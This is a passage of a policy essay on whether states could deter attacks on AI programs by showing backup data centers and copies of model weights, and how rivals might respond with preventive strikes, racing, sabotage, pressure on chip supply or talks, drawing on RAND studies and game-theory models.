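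The five copies could still be in one room. Maram, Bentov and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoAT* that all the copies might even be on the same hard disk, where a single accident could destroy them. They propose timing the custodian's access to the file. The custodian requests a signed timestamp from a server at a known location, reads pieces of the file, and then requests a second timestamp, including a short commitment to those pieces in the request. If the second timestamp comes soon enough after the first, the custodian must be near the server and have the file at hand.

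*GoAT* tested its system for over a week with ten servers in the United States and Britain, and reports locating files to within 1,000 kilometers, or about 500 in the best cases. That would be enough to tell a copy in Ohio from one in Scotland, but not to reliably tell one in the Emirates from one in Bahrain, and Iran hit Amazon data centers in both countries in the same attack. *Proofs of Data Residency* suggests first locating a server and then checking that the file is on that server's drives, which would help only if the location were accurate enough.

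Even perfect evidence of five distant copies wouldn't show that the program could continue. The copies might not be near any suitable chips, or the officials who share the decryption key might not survive an attack. The copies might also contain undetected sabotage. Juels and Kaliski point out that a custodian can pass every check and then refuse to release the file. A rival that knew roughly where the custodians were might also find and destroy all five copies, or steal one.

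### Switching off a site

The most direct way to show that a program could survive the loss of a site is to switch one off and continue the work elsewhere. Suppose an owner has three data centers and invites a rival's observers to all of them. Without warning, the observers choose which site to shut down and when. Engineers cut that site's power, and the observers at the other two measure how soon the work resumes and how fast it runs.

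The observers should measure training as well as whether the model still answers questions, since 16 chips may be enough to answer a few. Suppose the program does 100 units of training a day, stops for two days after the shutdown and then continues at 60 units a day. The rival learns that losing this site would stop training for two days and then slow it by 40 percent until the owner replaced the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking such figures with power meters and by repeating parts of the calculation on trusted computers, but both methods have unsolved technical problems.

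An owner could cheat during an exercise by borrowing chips from its customers for a few days. After a real attack, it might need the chips for many months, and the customers might refuse to lend them for that long. The observers could ask for a longer exercise, but each idle day would cost about $16 million for a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt site that lasts five years.

The exercise is also less severe than an attack because it leaves the chips, power lines and staff unharmed. Many of Amazon's customers in the Gulf resumed work elsewhere within days, but more than six months later Amazon still couldn't restore some of its own facilities. An exercise measures how quickly work can resume elsewhere, but gives little indication of how long it would take to replace a destroyed site.

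Showing observers that one site can take over from another also helps a rival plan an attack. The observers learn which site takes over from which, how long the switch takes and perhaps which network connections it needs. The rival could then strike the backup site first, or sabotage the software that transfers the work.

### Spare capacity in an allied country

Spare capacity in an allied country, one of Mueller's measures for denial, makes an attack less likely to succeed. It also makes an attack more dangerous for the attacker, who would have to strike another country to stop the program. The ally can publicly confirm that the capacity exists, and a bluff is riskier when a second government has to join it. But both governments might still announce a site long before any chips arrive. A rival would have better evidence if it could test the chips at the allied site, as it could during a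 visit to the owner's own sites.

A site abroad may be no safer than one at home, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf showed. The ally could also withdraw its support in a crisis, for example by cutting the site's power if a rival threatened to bomb it.

Storing an encrypted copy of the weights in an allied country is much cheaper than placing spare chips there, but the copy doesn't provide any compute. If the ally also holds the key, its employees become targets for spies.

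### When convincing a rival helps it attack

Openness causes a similar problem in arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might secretly build weapons and another that wants to check that it isn't. More openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also give the monitoring state a military advantage. Inspectors might, for example, collect targeting information or recruit spies. If convincing the monitoring state takes more openness than the other state can safely allow, they can't make a deal.

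Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996. It believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States continued to suspect hidden weapons programs and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, partly because spies could count them without inspections.

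These cases concern states that want to prove restraint, while the owner of a resilient program wants to prove that the program could survive an attack. The same conflict still applies, and it can make a less convincing display the better deterrent. Suppose a rival has a 0.9 chance of destroying a program's main site and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a spare site exists. If it exists, the rival has a 0.3 chance of finding and destroying it. The table shows how two displays would change the rival's estimate of its chance of stopping the program.

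| | Belief that the spare exists | Chance of destroying it if it exists | Chance of stopping the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Visit to the spare site | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Timed replies from its chips | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The visit leaves the rival almost certain that the spare exists, but it also makes an attack look more likely to succeed. The timed replies are less convincing but reveal much less about where to aim. A visit would work better if the spare site were well protected, because knowing its location would then help the rival less.

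Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst where inspectors would also come across other secrets. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this makes AI much harder to inspect than nuclear energy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but checking an advanced AI model could expose algorithms, training data and military uses. An owner displaying its resilience can avoid some of this exposure by choosing narrower evidence, such as a count of chips or a block of an encrypted file, which reveals nothing about how the model works.

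In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues for openness. She thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell how far along their rivals are, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Mueller warns that openness about AI development may make rivals less suspicious but also tends to make them better able to attack. A state could partly follow both pieces of advice by publishing its models' test results and keeping quiet about its backup sites.

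### Public claims and a ranking

Some public statements about AI resilience resemble deterrent displays but had other purposes. Amazon tells customers about its availability zones to show that its service is reliable. The plan to disperse the Emirati campus became public through unnamed sources. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is a proposal to the United States and doesn't display existing capacity. None of these cases shows a government or AI company advertising redundant capacity to deter an attack. One may still have done so, and a private demonstration to a rival might leave no public record.

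The table ranks the displays by how strongly each should convince a skeptical rival that the program could keep working, with 1 as the most convincing. In the cost column, 1 is the cheapest, assuming the owner already has spare sites at home. Both rankings are rough judgments. Timed replies from chips would rank as more convincing if engineers made the chips' keys more secure.

| Display | Credibility | Cost | Easiest bluff | What helps an attacker | What is possible now |
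|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a site that observers choose | 1 | 5 | Borrowing customers' chips for a few days | Which sites replace each other, and how quickly | The exercise, but some ways of checking the work are only proposed |
| Visit to a second data center, with chip tests | 2 | 4 | Showing chips that aren't free to take over | Location, layout and security | Visits and simple tests; permanent foreign monitoring is only proposed |
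| Spare capacity in an allied country | 3 | 6 | Announcing a site before it has chips | Another location, and a government to threaten | Yes |
| Timed replies from chips in distant regions | 4 | 3 | Copying the chips' secret keys | Approximate regions | Early methods, which a determined state could probably defeat |
| Buildings and power visible to satellites | 5 | 1 | Heating an empty building | Little that a rival can't already see | Yes |
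| Proofs that distant custodians hold the weights | 6 | 2 | Storing a worthless file | Approximate regions of the custodians | Storage proofs are in use; location proofs are experimental |

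## How a rival might respond to an AI program it cannot stop

A rival that accepts it can't stop an AI program may fear the program as much as before, and it will probably look for other ways to act on that fear. If the owner is still building its spare sites, the rival may also decide to attack before they open.

### When states attack to avoid falling behind

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the race to AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Their definition of AGI, unlike Mueller's, doesn't require the AI to be able to improve itself.

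Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). They are the shift in power a state expects, how well a preventive strategy would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Conflict here includes a rival making extreme demands once it is stronger, even if it never uses force. The last column of the table adds how resilience could affect each variable.

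| Variable | More pressure to attack | Less pressure to attack | Effect of resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AGI brings sudden, lasting and decisive advantages | AI spreads slowly, so others can catch up | None directly |
| Effectiveness of an attack | The program depends on a few vulnerable sites | The program has dispersed, hardened or spare sites | Makes an attack less effective |
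| Cost of an attack | The attacker expects to avoid a general war | An attack would probably start a general war | Forces the attacker into a larger, riskier attack |
| Inevitability of conflict | Leaders expect war or extreme demands | Leaders think they can live with a stronger rival | Little, unless reassurance comes with it |

In the earlier formula, pD > C, p represents effectiveness and C represents cost. The other two variables both affect D, the harm the attacker expects if it leaves the program alone. Suppose a state would lose 50 units if a stronger rival turned on it. D is 5 if the state thinks the chance of that is 10 percent, but 30 if it thinks the chance is 60 percent, even though the rival's data centers are the same in both cases.

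The study finds that an attack on an advanced AI program is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. In Clark's paraphrase, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up if AI reaches the economy and the armed forces slowly. To make attacks less effective, the study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers if AGI turns out to depend on very large computing sites. It also warns that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they thought force could save them from a hostile rival without starting a general war.

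The study considers three scenarios and concludes that the absolute probability of war is low. Its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also concludes that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Critics and defenders of MAIM have mostly worried about the opposite case, in which a trailing state attacks the leader.

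The four variables suggest a reason for this result. A state that already has AGI knows what AGI can do, so it doesn't have to guess how much power it would lose if another state had it too. It might also use its AI to find targets or limit retaliation. A country in second place may therefore need resilience more than the leader does, and may face a stronger attacker. But this argument comes from a framework and not from past cases, since no state has yet attacked another to stop it from developing AGI.

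### What leaders believe about AGI

Until AGI arrives, the shift in power is only something leaders expect. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even AGI wouldn't allow a reliable first strike against a nuclear power that had prepared for one. But Mueller points out that a state might attack because it feared its rival was about to gain this ability, even if gaining it was technically impossible. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state in this position might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

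A RAND exercise provides some evidence that such beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to get it wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, the participants were only giving advice in an exercise and did not have to live with the consequences, as real leaders would.

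According to Clark, people who advise governments face an uncomfortable choice, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but could also make them more willing to attack. The owner of a resilient program has a similar problem. If it tells its voters that its AI will dominate the century and tells its rival that nobody can stop the program, the rival will hear both messages.

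### Breakwater

In April 2026 RAND described Breakwater, a game it had developed to study attacks on AI programs. The game concerns the United States and China, either of which might attack parts of the other's AI ecosystem to secure a lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. They could use means such as military force and cyberattacks.

According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game addresses three questions: when competitors would resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its lessons from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, and it is too early to treat them as evidence of what governments would do.

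A game like this could test the argument for revealing resilience fairly directly. The organizers could tell some players that the rival's spare data centers are already running and tell others that the centers will open in six months, then compare how often each group attacks.

### Root's models

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study the same rivalry, starting with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation gives both countries the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

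In a made-up example, each country gains 6 units from AI if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage takes 1 unit from the saboteur and 5 from the victim, but gives the saboteur 3 units in relative power. The table shows what one country gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 1 |
| Sabotage | 8 | 3 |

Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever its rival does, so both sabotage and each gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back. Now suppose both make their programs so resilient that sabotage does only a fifth of the damage and brings only a fifth of the gain. Holding back then becomes the better choice for both. A country that sabotages a restrained rival gets 5.6, which is less than the 6 it would get by holding back. Against a rival that sabotages, it gets 4.6 by also sabotaging and 5 by holding back.

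Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilizing weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that they make the competition worse. If, in the example, keeping such a weapon from the rival raises the gain from fully successful sabotage from 3 units to 10, a fifth of that gain is 2 units. This is more than the attacker loses by carrying out the sabotage, so sabotage is worthwhile again despite the resilience. Discouraging an attack therefore takes more resilience when the stakes are higher.

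Root finds that allowing preemptive strikes also makes the rivalry less stable, as does repeating the game. The effect of repetition is surprising because players who expect to meet again can usually punish cheating, which helps them cooperate. Repetition may be destabilizing here because an AI lead grows each round, so a country that falls far behind can no longer punish anyone.

In the last version of the model, both countries also face growing dangers from misuse, the spread of AI to others, and AI that doesn't do what its developers intended. These shared dangers could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against the spread of AGI. Root's results follow from the payoffs he assumes, so they show which beliefs would lead to sabotage but not how likely sabotage is.

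### Attacking now or waiting

A one-shot model leaves out the timing of an attack. Suppose a rival doesn't yet know whether a program is dangerous, but will find out if it waits. Attacking lowers the rival's payoff by 4 units. Leaving a dangerous program alone lowers it by 10, and leaving a harmless one alone doesn't change it. Let p be the probability that the program is dangerous.

If the rival could still attack after finding out, it would attack only a dangerous program. Waiting therefore costs 4p on average, which is less than 4 unless the rival is already certain of the danger. If the program will soon be beyond reach, the rival can't use what it learns, and waiting costs 10p. Attacking now is better when

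10p > 4, or p > 0.4

| Chance that the program is dangerous | Cost of attacking now | Cost of waiting if an attack stays possible | Cost of waiting if the program will soon be beyond reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

Facing the same 0.6 chance of danger from the program, the rival waits if it can still attack later but attacks now if it can't.

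Usually the rival won't be sure whether it will lose the option to attack. If c is the chance that the program gets beyond reach before the rival learns the truth, the expected loss from waiting is p × (4 + 6c). With p at 0.6 and c at 0.2, that loss is about 3.1, so the rival waits. If the owner then announces the unfinished backup sites it meant as a deterrent, and this raises c to 0.7, the expected loss rises to about 4.9 and the rival attacks.

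Once sites are finished, they discourage an attack. So far, the model has assumed that an attack always works. If it works with probability q, attacking is worthwhile only when 10 × p × q is greater than 4. Once q falls below 0.4, the rival shouldn't attack even if it is certain that the program is dangerous. Resilience is therefore most likely to provoke an attack when the rival expects it soon but can still attack successfully.

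There is some evidence that governments reason this way. Rubio complained about a conventional "shield" that Iran was still building around its nuclear program. Unfinished forces in Cuba raised the same worry in 1962. But the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and didn't do it. In the model, this makes sense if the attack would have cost more than 10p. An attack on a nuclear power's data centers could cost far more than 4 units, which would also help explain why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely.

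### Announcing resilience at the right time

The simplest lesson for an owner is to finish its spare sites before advertising them. This is hard with large data centers, because a rival can watch the construction by satellite. But a backup site looks much like any commercial data center, so an owner could build several for ordinary business and reveal only after they open that they can take over a training run. A careful rival might still work this out from the network connections or the number of sites.

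The owner could also make the program look less dangerous before closing off the option of an attack. If inspectors persuade the rival that p is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the rival loses at most 3 units by waiting and doesn't attack, even if the program will soon be beyond reach. The inspections have to come before the spare sites open, because the rival must decide whether to attack before then.

Rivals may also misunderstand a display completely. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organize with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Moving staff to a backup data center could cause the same confusion. The owner might mean to show that an attack would fail, but the rival might think the owner was preparing to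 start a war.

### Racing

If a rival can't slow the owner's program, it can try to speed up its own. It is likely to do this if it has enough chips, money and engineers to have a chance of catching up, or if it thinks finishing a close second would still protect it. The Soviet Union couldn't prevent the United States from building the atomic bomb, so it built its own and tested it in 1949.

RAND researchers who modeled the AI race concluded that incentives will continue to favor faster development until states find ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the global risks. Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

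V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker suffers in either case. If π is 0.5 and I is 10, the prize has to be worth 120 units when D is 100 and 1,020 when D is 1,000, so the attacker has a stronger reason to wait when retaliation would do more damage.

In the paper's AGI race, the size of the expected disaster, D, doesn't affect a country's decision to deploy AGI. The country that comes second can't retaliate, and a country that waits doesn't make a shared catastrophe any less likely, because its rival carries on. This conclusion assumes that the winner completely dominates everyone else. D matters again if coming second is worth something or if both countries can agree to wait.

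A race is less violent than an attack, but it can also endanger the owner. Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. An owner that has protected its program from sabotage could still suffer from an accident in its rival's rushed program.

### Threats against other targets

A rival could threaten something else the owner values instead of the data centers. This is more likely if the rival already has a way to cause harm and the owner cares more about the new target than about the AI program. North Korea's artillery threat to Seoul is one precedent. Iran's strikes on the Amazon data centers are only a partial precedent, because Iran was retaliating for a war, not pressuring an AI program.

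A rival could respond by nonmilitary means. The Atlantic Council's *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames Report* (2020) describes games in which the United States invested in advanced conventional weapons. Experts playing China and Russia responded by funding proxies, cyber operations, propaganda and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure investment program. They thought these indirect measures could offset the American technology. The games weren't about AI programs, but a rival that couldn't reach a protected data center might make a similar choice.

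RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* examined one such campaign in seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploited Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and sabotage quickly enough to respond. The games suggest that threatening retaliation might not deter a campaign whose organizer is hard to identify. They don't show that China would choose these attacks, because RAND wrote them into the scenario.

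Hardening data centers does not protect the owner's power grid or public trust, so these and other weaknesses become more attractive targets to a rival. This supports Mazarr's case for making the rest of society more resilient.

### Pressure on the chip supply

An owner with plenty of spare sites still needs new chips to fill them. A rival is likely to put pressure on the chip supply if it controls an essential part of that supply or can threaten a country that does. Like an attack on chip factories, this pressure works best early.

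The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China can't cut off American chip designs in response, but it could put pressure on Taiwan, where a blockade or an attack would disrupt chip supplies to both countries. A Chinese government might accept that disruption if it thought the United States was gaining more from each year's chips. But a blockade or an attack would also give many other countries a reason to object.

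Restricting a rival's access to chips may not stop its AI program. Sanctions on centrifuge parts didn't stop North Korea from building its plant at Yongbyon, though smuggling enough chips for a frontier data center would be much harder. The program's owner can also prepare by stockpiling chips, although they become outdated within a few years.

### Harsher means

Good computer security could push a rival toward physical force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, a deterrence regime like MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

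A rival without a cheap method of attack may settle for talks because the remaining attacks are so expensive. Whether it does depends on the stakes. Suppose a cyberattack costs the rival 1 unit and removes 30 percent of the harm it fears, missiles cost 9 units and remove 50 percent, and talks cost 1 unit and remove 20 percent.

| Harm the rival fears | Gain from a cyberattack | Gain from missiles | Gain from talks |
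|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

A rival that fears 10 units of harm and one that fears 30 both prefer a cyberattack. If the owner makes cyberattacks impossible, the first turns to talks and the second to missiles. So the argument and the reply can both be right, but about different rivals. The owner can also offer more in talks. If talks removed 30 percent of the harm, even the second rival would prefer them to missiles.

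Iran is the closest precedent for escalation, since its enemies attacked it with Stuxnet years before they bombed it. But the 2015 nuclear agreement came between the two attacks, so Iran is a precedent for negotiation as well as force. The case doesn't show that better Iranian computer security would have led to earlier bombing.

A nuclear power would probably fire missiles at another only if it feared for its survival and expected the war to stay limited. Some Americans already discuss such strikes. In 2026, one analyst argued that in extreme circumstances Washington should consider striking the data centers behind a Chinese AGI, even before China finished building it, while weighing the risk of a general war.

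A government that wants to use force may also try to make the program's owner seem responsible. In 1914, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rising power, but they insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. A rival might start with harassment too minor to justify retaliation, hoping the owner will overreact.

Failed sabotage can leave the saboteur worse off. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI companies, the US government would become more involved in managing the risks from AI. That could give the companies better protection and make the next attempt harder.

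### Negotiation

Talks are likely if both governments fear something neither can prevent alone, and if each can offer a limit that the other can check. The program's resilience helps by ruling out easy sabotage, but it also makes the owner less dependent on an agreement, and an owner that feels completely safe may see no reason to offer anything.

Shared dangers could give a rival a reason to cooperate. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China can manage the misuse of AGI alone, such as terrorists using it to develop new weapons, and that both want to avoid a war caused by miscalculation. It cites a modest precedent from November 2024, when the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND doesn't expect further progress without deliberate diplomacy.

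Some Chinese experts also favor talks. A publication by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at a Beijing university, argues that instability from AI in one country can quickly spread to others, so AI safety should be an important topic at any high-level meeting between the two governments. It also says that no major power wants to fall behind. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country.

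The possibility of mutual restraint seems to contradict the models in which both countries race or sabotage each other. Much of the disagreement is about whether one country's restraint changes what the other does. If China would build AGI at full speed anyway, an American pause wouldn't make a catastrophe much less likely. If each country pauses only while it can see the other pausing, restraint reduces the danger for both. The argument for restraint therefore depends more on verification than on goodwill, and AI programs are still difficult to inspect.

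The two governments could begin with a narrower agreement than a limit on AI development. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would enforce common standards that make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. The standards would at least give a rival that couldn't stop the owner's program a better idea of what the program was for.

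The owner has more to offer while its spare sites are unfinished, because it can delay them or let inspectors in before they open. The rival is also most tempted to attack during this period, so an owner that plans to negotiate should probably start talks before it announces the sites.
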